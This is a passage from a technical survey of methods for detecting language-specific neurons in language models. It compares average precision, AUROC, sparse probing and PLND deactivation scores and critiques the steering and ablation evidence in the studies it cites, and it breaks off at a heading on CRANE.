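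The scale also shifts with the language set. If p is the share of texts in the target language, chance AP is about p, and for large samples the minimum is approximately

AP_min = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) ln(1 − p)

With two equally represented languages, chance-level average precision (AP) is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.31. With ten, chance level is 0.10 and the minimum is 0.05. An AP of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with two languages but well above chance with ten.

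### Steering with the top and bottom neurons

Kojima and colleagues tested their neurons by using them to change the language of generated text. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, fixed the selected neurons at their median values for the target language, and generated 100 texts. An automatic language identifier then counted how many were in the target language. The table gives averages over the six languages for two multilingual models, XGLM and BLOOM, and for the mostly English Llama2:

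| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

The bottom neurons clearly affect which language the model generates. In BLOOM, fixing the top Chinese neurons produced Chinese in only 1% of texts, while fixing the bottom ones produced it in 89%. For German, fixing the top neurons worked in 60% of texts and fixing the bottom ones worked in none. The gain from fixing both groups together is harder to interpret because it involves changing twice as many neurons.

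The average for Llama2 combines very different results for English and the other languages. The model wrote English in 83% of texts even without intervention. For the other five languages, intervention raised the average share of texts in the target language from 0.8% to 25%, with Chinese reaching 50% and French only 7%.

Steering also worked in BLOOM for German and Japanese, which are not in the model's listed training data. The combined intervention produced German in 86% of texts and Japanese in 97%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that small amounts of both languages got into the data by accident.

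A second experiment tested the quality of the output. The prompt told the model to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one, so the choice depended on the neurons. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. On one of the three translation datasets, fixing a language's neurons in Llama2-7B raised the share of answers in that language from 1% to 67%, averaged over five languages, and raised BLEU from 2.3 to 15.5. In BLOOM the share rose from 0% to 20%, but BLEU rose only from 0.9 to 1.1. In BLOOM and XGLM, fixing the neurons changed the language without producing a translation. BLOOM often wrote unrelated text or repeated the English source, and XGLM tended to answer with the word "Deutsch" when the researchers fixed its German neurons.

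Fixing neurons at a constant value can also lower output quality when the model already usually answers in the requested language. When the prompt explicitly requested German, Llama2-7B answered in German 96% of the time without intervention. Fixing its German neurons raised this to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Fixing a neuron removes all variation in its activation, including any variation that the model uses for something other than choosing a language.

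As with LAPE, steering a model with these neurons does not show that the model depends on them. In earlier work on concepts, Suau and colleagues found that fixing expert units at higher values could introduce a concept, but setting the same units to zero was not an effective way to remove it.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Average activation suits a property that is present throughout a text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.3 on ordinary French tokens and 3 on French names. In an English text of 30 tokens with one French name, the neuron's highest activation is 3, as high as on any French text. Its average activation is only about 0.1, so the English text correctly ranks below the French ones.

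Very different neurons can have the same average activation. A neuron with an activation of 4 on one token in twenty and 0 on the rest averages 0.2, as does a neuron that stays at 0.2 throughout. The first might respond to a single common French word and the second to French in general, but they have the same AP if they rank the texts in the same order. Positive and negative values can also cancel. A neuron with an activation of +1 on half of the French tokens and −1 on the other half averages 0, the same as a neuron that never responds.

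The average also mixes early and late positions in a text. Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, criticise earlier detectors for using whole texts, since a model generating its sixth token can use only the tokens before it. They computed AP at several generation steps, each time averaging the activations only up to that step. Their main model was SeamlessM4T, which turns speech or text into text, and they used 1,000 synthetic recordings in each of five languages.

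The step at which neurons were chosen had a large effect on steering. The researchers selected the top and bottom 1,000 neurons during speech recognition and fixed them at their medians to switch the output between European and East Asian languages. They measured success by the share of output tokens in the target script, which was less than 1% for neurons chosen at step 1 but averaged 68% for step 6 and 81% for step 11. Random neurons and neurons from the middle of the AP ranking had almost no effect at any step.

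The result does not hold for Qwen2-Audio, the other model in the study. Neurons for switching from German to Japanese worked in 17% of tokens when chosen at step 1 and in less than 0.1% when chosen at step 6 or 11. For switching from French to Chinese, neurons chosen at later steps worked better.

The criticism of whole-text averages is also weaker than it sounds. These models generate text from left to right, so text after the sixth token does not change the activation there. Averaging over the whole text does, however, give early positions little weight. If the neurons that set the output language differ from those that maintain it, a whole-text average would favour the neurons that maintain it.

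### Neurons that two languages share

AP uses the same negative label for every non-target language. If a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish, the 500 Spanish texts count as errors when French is the target, and vice versa. The neuron's AP is about 0.50 for either language, even if it never responds to the other four. A neuron that responds to only a third of French texts, and to nothing else, has about the same AP for French. The shared neuron is more reliable, but AP doesn't reflect this because there is no label for "French or Spanish".

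Some shared neurons are still selected despite the penalty. When the prompt asked Llama2-7B for a Japanese translation, fixing its Chinese neurons led the model to answer in Chinese 96% of the time. Fixing the neurons for any of the other non-Japanese languages produced that language at most 3% of the time. Kojima and colleagues attribute this to neurons that fire similarly in Chinese and Japanese, as the neuron sets for these two languages overlap more than those of other pairs in this model.

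Later studies have used two other scores with the same kind of labels. One is the correlation ratio, usually defined as the share of the variance in a neuron's activation explained by the difference between the two groups' averages. The other is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a randomly chosen text in the target language than on a randomly chosen text from the other languages. The table compares the scores for invented neurons, with French as the target and 500 texts in each of six languages. Each neuron's activation is either high or low, with just enough random variation to break ties.

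| Neuron | AP | Correlation ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on French only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High on French and Spanish | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Same on all six languages | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Low on French and Spanish | 0.095 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Low on French only | 0.089 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

AP penalises sharing between languages heavily at the top of the scale but hardly at all at the bottom. The neuron that is high on both languages covers only 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the neuron that is low on both covers more than 90% of the distance from chance to the minimum. The bottom 1,000 neurons for a language are therefore more likely than the top 1,000 to include shared neurons.

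The correlation ratio treats both directions alike, so it does not show which one a neuron has. It also depends on the activation values, not just their order, so a neuron that separates French perfectly scores below 1 if its activation varies a lot between French texts. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* uses the ratio mainly to describe neurons already selected by another score because they move the model's internal representation towards or away from a region specific to one language. The paper treats 0.1 as a sign of correlation, 0.25 as moderately strong and 0.5 as strong. By that standard, the invented neuron shared by French and Spanish correlates moderately strongly with each.

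The paper also tests for sharing directly by assigning the label 1 to the target's whole language family instead of the target language alone. In LLaMA3-8B, this raised the average ratio for the top 100 early-layer neurons from 0.02 to 0.11 for Dutch and from 0.03 to 0.11 for Italian. These neurons would have seemed almost unrelated to either language if the paper had used only single-language labels.

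Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use AUROC in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Chance is 0.5 for any number of languages, and scores are symmetric around it, so one pair of cut-offs can select neurons at both ends. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 54 prompts asking for the opposites of six words in nine languages, and kept neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They list a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because a neuron can activate positively for one thing and negatively for another.

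They compute AUROC from attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron contributes to the model's top predictions, rather than from activations. This changes what a low score means. One late-layer neuron listed for Hindi has an AUROC of 0 because it contributes negatively to the top predictions on Hindi prompts and contributes nothing on the others. In Kojima and colleagues' method, a neuron at the bottom of the ranking has a low activation on the language but may still contribute strongly to the output.

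Each language has only six prompts in this experiment, so a single prompt can decide whether a neuron passes the cut-off. A neuron that contributes on five of a language's prompts and on none in any other language has an AUROC of 0.917, a value that recurs in the lists. If it contributed on only four, its AUROC would be 0.833, which is below the cut-off.

AUROC can also be high for neurons shared between languages. With nine languages, a neuron that responds equally to two of them and not to the rest scores 0.94 for each, which passes the 0.9 cut-off. Arora and colleagues' lists probably include such a neuron. It is in the last layer, and an automatic description links it to conjunctions such as "e". Its AUROC is 0.965 for Spanish and 0.910 for Italian, and it appears in both languages' lists.

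## Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how few neurons a classifier needs to recognise a language, whereas average precision and AUROC score each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues developed their version of the method in 2023 to study how language models represent more than 100 features of text, including nine languages.

### The k-sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights, so it can read only k neurons. If āⱼ is neuron j's average activation on a text, a probe for French computes

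s = b + Σ_{j∈S} wⱼāⱼ,  P(French) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where S is a set of at most k neurons from one layer, and the weights wⱼ and the offset b are learned. With k = 1, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron's average activation.

The procedure for one language and one layer has five steps:

1. Label the texts in the target language 1 and all other texts 0.
2. Rank the layer's neurons by the difference between their average activations on the two groups, and keep the top 1,024.
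3. Select k of these neurons.
4. Fit a logistic regression that reads only those k neurons, weighting the examples so that both groups count equally.
5. Measure the F1 score on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. With nine equally common languages, a probe that labels every text French has an F1 of 0.20. A probe on a neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish, and to no other language, can reach 0.67.

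Step 3 is the difficult one. A layer of the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons, which can form about 8 × 10²¹ different sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods, with these results:

| Selection method | F1 with k = 1 | F1 with k = 8 | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference between group averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
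| F-statistic (variance between groups relative to variance within them) | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Largest weights in a classifier with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Exact search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

These figures are averages over all the features and models, using the best layer for each combination. The paper plots its scores for individual languages instead of listing them. With one neuron, the choice of method makes little difference. With eight, the exact search does not score highest, probably because it considered only the top 50 neurons and was limited to 60 seconds.

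The table also shows why small values of k are more informative. Selecting neurons by group averages beats random selection by 0.26 with one neuron but by only 0.14 with eight, because a classifier that can combine many neurons does fairly well even when they are chosen at random.

### What the curve over k shows

Plotting F1 against k gives an indication of how a model represents a feature. If one neuron is dedicated to French, F1 is near its maximum at k = 1 and the curve is almost flat. If French is spread over many weakly informative neurons, F1 keeps rising as k grows. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case of the second pattern when they probed for false statements. Probes using few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%.

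A probe's performance may rise with the number of neurons it uses for more than one reason. The model may use superposition, which means storing more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons that also serve other features. But it may also have separate neurons for French verbs, French nouns and French function words. Each neuron would be specialised, but a probe would need all three to recognise French reliably. Precision and recall can help distinguish these cases. A neuron with high precision and low recall probably responds to something narrower than the language, while low precision and high recall suggest that it responds to something broader, such as Romance languages.

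A flat curve shows that one neuron is enough to recognise the language, but other neurons might have worked equally well.

### The French neuron

The language experiment used 28,084 text sequences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over each sequence and fitted a separate probe for each language.

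Because such averages can hide a neuron that responds only to certain French words, the researchers took the neurons they had found and recorded their activations on every token of a larger body of text. The French neuron was active on French tokens in general, not just on a subset such as nouns.

They also compared the same token in different contexts. Many tokens occur in several languages with different meanings. "Die", for example, is a verb in English and an article in German. Some neurons activate strongly on such a token in one language and weakly in another, which suggests that these neurons help the model interpret ambiguous tokens.

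Fixing a single neuron at zero on every token raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Other languages were almost unaffected. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect of removing one was 40 times smaller. This would fit larger models spreading the same work over more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

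*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examined a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model more closely. The neuron separated German from English text with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%, so in this case a one-neuron probe had found a neuron that the model clearly uses. Part of the effect was direct, because the neuron raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest came through neurons in later layers that complete frequent German sequences only when the German neuron is active.

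### Redundant neurons

The same study shows that a German neuron found by probing need not be the only one. Quirke and colleagues fitted a one-neuron probe to every neuron at many points during training. Of the 12,288 neurons, 229 reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, so the finished model has fewer. But a researcher who had run a probe with k = 1 at the peak would have reported one neuron and missed many others.

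With larger k, the problem depends on how the method selects neurons. Suppose that neuron V is a near-copy of neuron U, and that neuron W is less accurate but makes different mistakes:

| Neurons the probe reads | F1 |
|---|---|
| U | 0.95 |
| V | 0.94 |
| W | 0.80 |
| U and V | 0.95 |
| U and W | 0.98 |

An exact search for the best pair returns U and W. It leaves out V, the second-best neuron in the layer, because V adds nothing to a probe that already uses U. Ranking neurons by group averages scores each one separately, so it would probably keep both U and V and produce a slightly worse classifier. This may be why methods that select neurons jointly do better at k = 8 in the comparison above.

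Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest classifier may omit important neurons. They suggest iterative pruning, which involves removing the selected neurons from the candidates, fitting a new probe and repeating until accuracy drops.

Another remedy is to change the penalty on the weights. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained probes for grammatical categories with an elastic-net penalty:

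λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

If a classifier must give two identical neurons a combined weight of 2, the first term (L1, or lasso) is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two split it, so the classifier may drop either neuron. The second term (L2, or ridge) gives a penalty of 4 if one neuron has weight 2, but only 2 if each has weight 1. The second term therefore keeps groups of similar neurons together.

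The choice of penalty strongly affects which neurons a study reports. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared rankings of neurons for parts of speech in BERT. The top neurons under the lasso and elastic-net penalties overlapped by up to 64%, but those under ridge never overlapped with another method's by more than 29%.

### Cues that correlate with language

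A probe can only learn what distinguishes the labelled texts, which may not be the language itself. Gurnee and colleagues note that their Europarl sequences are similar in style and topic, so a neuron might respond to a style associated with one language. A neuron might also respond to script. Greek is the only one of the nine languages not written in the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that responds to Greek letters, including those in mathematical formulas, could be mistaken for a Greek-language neuron.

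The choice of comparison texts matters just as much. Quirke and colleagues compared German only with English, so a neuron that responds to both German and Dutch, or to every language except English, could score as well as one that responds only to German.

A neuron can also distinguish a language by responding to a single word in the prompts. Arora and colleagues list a first-layer neuron whose attribution scores separate English prompts from all others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. According to its automatic description, it responds to tokens corresponding to "Answer". The neuron probably reflects the wording of the English prompts and might not help much to recognise other English text.

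A neuron can have a high F1 score for one feature even when most of its activations come from something else. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen negative examples that they hardly affected the score. It would be just as hard to notice that a "French" neuron also responded to some rare kind of English text.

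### Decoding and use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made the best-known case against identifying neurons with probes. They criticised the practice, which goes back to work such as *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), of training a classifier on all neurons and ranking them by the size of their weights in the classifier. Researchers then usually judged the ranking by the same classifier's accuracy using only the top neurons.

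Antverg and Belinkov's first objection is that a probe's accuracy depends on both the neuron ranking and the classifier. To separate the two, they combined two classifiers with several rankings, including random and reversed ones. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute (such as tense or gender) and layer in multilingual BERT. In about half, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own ranking. One of the classifiers also tended to memorise the labels of individual words, which raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

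The other objection is that a neuron can contain information that the model does not use. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by shifting the top-ranked neurons from their average for one value of an attribute towards their average for another, for example from singular to plural. They counted how often the model then predicted the same word with the attribute changed. For Spanish number in the last layer, the results were:

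| Ranking | Predictions changed as intended | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 40% | 80 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 23% | 150 |
| Greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier | 16% | 140 |

The Gaussian method did worst in the intervention tests, although it had generally given the highest probing accuracy with small sets of neurons. The difference between averages, which is essentially the score Gurnee and colleagues use for their initial filter, did best in most of these tests despite usually being less accurate than the other methods in probing. These results concern grammatical attributes in BERT, so they do not show that the same score is best for finding language-specific neurons in current models.

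Gurnee and colleagues reply that sparse probes largely avoid the first problem. A probe with few weights has little capacity to memorise, and an exact search finds the best set of neurons without relying on a ranking. This argument is convincing for k = 1, where it is easy to try every candidate, but weaker for larger k, because the search covers only 50 neurons and often runs out of time. On the second problem, they concede that probing offers limited insight into causation, and they support their case studies with ablations.

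Since nobody knows the correct set of neurons, Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as evidence that a neuron matters. Among the six methods they tested, the difference between averages agreed best with the rest. Comparing methods avoids judging a ranking by its own classifier, but methods that all measure decodability can agree on a neuron that the model never uses.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, repeats Antverg and Belinkov's advice to evaluate neurons with a different kind of method from the one that found them. It also describes studies that "ablate" neurons inside the probing classifier, including one by Durrani and colleagues. Such a test shows which neurons the classifier needs, without showing whether the language model needs them too.

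Several experiments confirm that probes can decode information a model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover linguistic properties from models that could not use them for their task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features. Removing features important for both the probe and the model's output changed the model's behaviour much more often than removing the same number of features important only for the probe.

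Quirke and colleagues provide the clearest example for language identity. Their German neuron reached an F1 of 0.9 by the model's 13th checkpoint. Disabling it raised the loss on German by just 0.4% at the 20th checkpoint, but by more than 10% by the 100th. A probe would therefore have identified the neuron long before the model depended on it. The researchers also disabled the other 229 neurons one at a time, and most had no noticeable effect on the loss, but this does not rule out groups of neurons that can replace one another.

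Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that information about language can be highly redundant. They estimated the directions in activation space that best distinguish eleven languages and removed them from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With ten directions removed, the accuracy of existing language classifiers fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, at the layers the study singled out. New classifiers trained on the remaining information still scored above 99.7%. If so much information survives the removal of the most informative directions, a neuron's ability to identify a language is weak evidence that the model relies on that neuron.

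Decodable information can affect what a model does. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, took the direction that best separated English from Chinese in one layer of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a multiple of it during generation switched the output from English to Chinese, and 99.4% of characters were in Chinese script. With a random change of the same size, 2.7% were. The direction can therefore control the output language, although other directions might do so too.

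### Recent probes for language identity

Recent studies have more often probed units other than feed-forward neurons for language identity. *AbsTopK* (2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders with sparse probes on five groups of tasks, one of which was language identification. It averaged each autoencoder feature over a text, chose the k features whose averages differed most between classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* instead selected features by the entropy of their activation probabilities. These features identified languages about as well as fastText, a standard language identifier.

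*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) trained ordinary linear probes, which can use every coordinate, on a Qwen2.5 model. The probes scored between 87% and 96% depending on the layer and test, and those on the first layer scored higher than those on the middle and last layers in every test. Early layers are close to the input tokens, so the probes may have relied heavily on script and characteristic words. These probes show that a layer contains information about language, but not how many neurons are needed to extract it.

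### Cost and output

All detectors must run the model over the texts to collect activations, so their running times differ mainly in the scoring that follows. Computing the difference between group averages takes a fraction of a second for a layer, while the exact search takes almost a minute even after discarding all but 50 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the fast score to find promising neurons and layers, and the exact search to refine the result.

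The more important difference is that a k-sparse probe returns k neurons that are sufficient to recognise a language, whereas LAPE and similar scores return every neuron beyond a cut-off. How many neurons they return depends on the score as well as the cut-off. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that, for the same four groups of languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' revised entropy score selected 1,329 shared neurons and DLN selected 465. Neither kind of output can replace the other, because a sparse probe's set gives little indication of how many neurons respond to French, and a list of all such neurons doesn't show how few would be enough to recognise French.

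Gurnee and colleagues used one-neuron probes to find the best neuron for each language, while Quirke and colleagues probed all neurons and kept those with an F1 above 0.85. The second method works like average precision, which also treats each neuron as a classifier, and it keeps neurons that are near-copies of each other.

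## Deactivation and relevance scores: PLND and CRANE

A probe can identify French from the activation of a neuron that the model never uses. Two detectors try to avoid this problem by scoring a neuron by what it contributes rather than by how well its activation identifies a language. Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), from Zhao and colleagues, measures how much a layer's output changes when one neuron is removed. CRANE, which Le and Li introduced in January 2026, traces the model's final prediction back to individual neurons, then disables the selected neurons to test them.

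### How PLND selects neurons

If h is the input to layer i, Tᵢ(h) is the layer's output, and Tᵢ∖N is the same layer with neuron N set to zero, the importance of N is the size of the difference:

Imp(N | h) = ‖Tᵢ∖N(h) − Tᵢ(h)‖₂

PLND computes this for every document c in a corpus C of one language. It keeps the neurons that reach a threshold ε on all of them:

Set for the language = {N : Imp(N | c) ≥ ε for every c in C}

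Removing neurons one at a time would take a separate computation for every neuron and document, so Zhao and colleagues derived formulas that score all the neurons in a layer at once. The word "parallel" in the method's name refers to this computation, not to parallel corpora (texts paired with their translations). PLND needs only unlabelled text in each language. The study used web text in English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna (a fine-tuned LLaMA-2) and Mistral.

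### The feed-forward formula

In a gated block, neuron j has the value zₜⱼ on token t and adds zₜⱼvⱼ to the output, where vⱼ is row j of W_down. Setting column j of W_up to zero makes zₜⱼ zero on every token and leaves the other neurons unchanged. The output on token t therefore changes by exactly zₜⱼvⱼ. Over the whole text,

Imp(j)² = Σₜ ‖zₜⱼvⱼ‖² = ‖vⱼ‖² Σₜ zₜⱼ²

Imp(j) = ‖zⱼ‖ · ‖vⱼ‖

where zⱼ is the list of the neuron's values on all tokens. The score is the norm of the neuron's activations multiplied by the norm of its output weights. One run of the model provides all the activations, and the output weights are fixed, so nothing has to be deactivated in practice.

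If a neuron has the values 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 1.2 on a text of four tokens, their norm is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0 + 1.44) = 1.3. If the neuron's output weights have a norm of 0.5, its importance is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The value of −0.4 counts as much as +0.4 would, so PLND can select neurons that LAPE treats as inactive.

Setting row j of W_down or column j of W_gate to zero removes the same term from the output. Zhao and colleagues count every row or column as a neuron, so a single neuron, as other studies define it, can appear in a PLND set more than once.

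The score also grows with the length of the text because the sum runs over all tokens. A neuron with the same typical activation scores about 3.2 times higher on a text ten times as long. A fixed threshold is therefore hardest for a neuron to pass on short documents.

PLND's formula includes nothing from later layers, so it measures a neuron's local contribution and not its effect on the final prediction. It ranks a neuron that adds a large vector above one that adds a small vector, even if the small vector determines the next word and later layers don't use the large one or another neuron cancels it out.

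Wang and colleagues used almost the same quantity to study neurons in BLOOMZ, a multilingual model. Their contribution score is |aⱼ| · ‖vⱼ‖ on a single token, divided by the total for the layer. On a question-answering task in ten languages, neurons active in all ten made up the largest part of the top 5% by this score. A method that selects neurons by the size of their contribution, without comparing languages, is therefore likely to select many shared neurons.

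### The approximation for attention

PLND also scores neurons in the attention part of each layer. For a text of T tokens, attention computes

Softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) come from multiplying the token vectors by W_Q, W_K and W_V. The softmax function turns the scores in QKᵀ into weights that determine how much information each token takes from every other token.

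Removing a column of W_V changes one column of the output, which is easy to compute exactly. Removing a column of W_Q is harder because it changes the scores inside the softmax. QKᵀ is a sum of one term per column, so removing column j subtracts the term Δⱼ = qⱼkⱼᵀ, where qⱼ and kⱼ are column j of Q and K. PLND approximates the neuron's importance by the resulting change in the attention weights:

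Imp(j) ≈ ‖Softmax((QKᵀ − Δⱼ) / √d) − Softmax(QKᵀ / √d)‖₂

This score leaves out V. If removing a neuron moves attention between tokens with almost the same value vector, the layer's output hardly changes, but the neuron still gets a high score. Removing column j of W_K subtracts the same Δⱼ as removing column j of W_Q, so the query and key neurons for that column always have equal scores.

Computing all columns at once requires storing T × T × d numbers, or about 4.1 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens and a layer with 4,096 columns. The parallel method therefore saves time but uses more memory.

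The approximation also differs in scale from the feed-forward formula. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, while changes in a feed-forward block's output are unbounded, so one threshold ε cannot be equally strict for both. The instructions for DAMO-NLP-SG's *multilingual_analysis*, the code released with the study, set the cut-off by rank instead, at 1,000 attention neurons and 2,000 feed-forward neurons per layer. Ranking within each layer avoids the scale problem, but it takes the same number of candidates from every layer, however little that layer's neurons contribute.

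### Two consequences of the selection rule

A neuron must pass on every document to be included in a set, so adding documents can remove neurons but never add any. Suppose a neuron has a 99.99% chance of passing on each document, independently of the others. Its chance of passing on all of them is 14% for 20,000 documents, but about one in 66 million for 180,000. Zhao and colleagues' smallest corpora, for Chinese, Spanish and Russian, had 20,000 texts, and their largest, for English, had 180,000. They chose these sizes to cover most of each language's vocabulary. The number of neurons in a set therefore depends partly on corpus size. A few odd documents, such as a list of numbers or a page in the wrong language, can also exclude a neuron that matters for nearly all normal text.

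The rule also doesn't compare languages. A neuron that contributes strongly to every text in every language is selected for all of them, like neuron D in the first section, whose removal harms French, Spanish and English equally. The study's deactivation tests suggest that the sets contain many such neurons. The table shows Vicuna's accuracy on XQuAD (reading comprehension) and X-CSQA (common-sense questions). For each non-English language, the researchers disabled its PLND neurons and tested both that language and English. The figures are averages over those non-English languages.

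| Test | Where the disabled neurons were | English, before and after | Other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | First eight layers | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 |
| XQuAD | Middle layers | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 |
| X-CSQA | Attention in the middle layers | 57.8 → 33.7 | 39.5 → 30.3 |

Disabling the neurons in the first eight layers harms their own language more than English, as expected of a language-specific set. In the middle layers, disabling them harms English at least as much as their own language. Disabling the Spanish neurons there reduced XQuAD accuracy from 55.7 to 28.6 in Spanish and from 57.5 to 29.5 in English.

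Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because the model reasons in English in its middle layers, whatever the language of the question. Even if they are right, a neuron that the model needs to reason about both Spanish and English questions is not specific to Spanish.

The result for the first eight layers also needs some caution, because the researchers chose the number of layers using Chinese XQuAD scores, keeping the setting that harmed Chinese most and English least. Disabling the Chinese neurons in eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, compared with 0.4 in six layers. But German, which wasn't used to choose the setting, also lost 9.6 points while English lost 1.8, so the selectivity doesn't come only from the tuning.

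A fine-tuning experiment provides more evidence that languages share neurons. Zhao and colleagues trained only the neurons that PLND identified for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, using 400 documents per language. Mistral's average English score rose from 41.1 to 44.6, although the training text contained no English. Training randomly chosen neurons instead gave a score of 40.8. The gain is easier to explain if many of the trained neurons are also used for English, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as a sign that neurons have distinct language responsibilities.

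### Retesting without the shared neurons

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues address the problem of shared neurons by leaving them active and disabling only the rest of the PLND sets for Mistral. The table shows the resulting accuracy on MGSM, the grade-school mathematics problems also used to test the revised version of LAPE.

| PLND neurons disabled | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 26.3 |
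| Full sets | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| All except those shared with English | 45.8 | 20.2 |
| All except those shared by all languages | 45.6 | 18.7 |

When the neurons that each language shares with English were left active, the other languages still lost 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 originally. Most of the damage in this test therefore came from neurons outside the English set. Leaving active the neurons common to all six languages, which make up 0.02% of the model's neurons, made even less difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the overlapping neurons are not language-agnostic, since disabling them along with the others did not harm English.

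This is good evidence that PLND finds some selective neurons, but the conclusion about the overlapping ones is too broad. All three interventions left the attention neurons in the middle layers active. When the researchers disabled the PLND neurons in Mistral's middle layers, including attention, English lost 7.8 points on the same test and the other languages lost 7.9. The retest therefore left out the part of the network where sharing with English mattered most. It also counted a neuron as shared with English only if it was in the English set, and a neuron had to pass on nine times as many documents to enter that set as to enter the Chinese one. A neuron used in almost all the English documents could fail on one and count as unshared.

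*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares importance across languages to select individual parameters rather than neurons. It fine-tuned copies of several models on English, Chinese and French. Parameters that were consistently important in all three languages formed a "core" set, separate from three language-specific sets. Zeroing the core set increased perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing a language-specific set had more selective effects. A detector based only on importance in French would have mixed core parameters with French-specific ones.

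### The summarisation experiment

In one test of PLND, Zhao and colleagues disabled each language's neurons, about 0.13% of the total, and had the models summarize news articles from XLSum. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Neurons disabled | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
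| Vicuna | Random | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Vicuna | The language's PLND set | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | None | 15.2 | 56.4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | Random | 15.4 | 55.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Mistral | The language's PLND set | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

These sets are clearly necessary for summarising in the four languages. The experiment does not show that each set is specific to its language, because it tested each language only with its own neurons disabled. It has no English results and no test of, for example, Chinese with the French neurons disabled.

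The random neurons are also a weak control. PLND selects neurons with large contributions, and most neurons contribute little to any given text, so disabling PLND's selections would do far more damage than disabling random neurons even if the model had no language-specific neurons. Disabling an equal number of neurons that score highly for a different language would have been a better comparison.

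A narrower version of the experiment did include English. Disabling only the PLND neurons in the last layers lowered Vicuna's average for the other languages to 25.7 and left English at 13.1. The collapse to 0.37 therefore depends on neurons in earlier layers, including the middle ones, where disabling PLND neurons also harmed English in other tests.

### How CRANE attributes relevance

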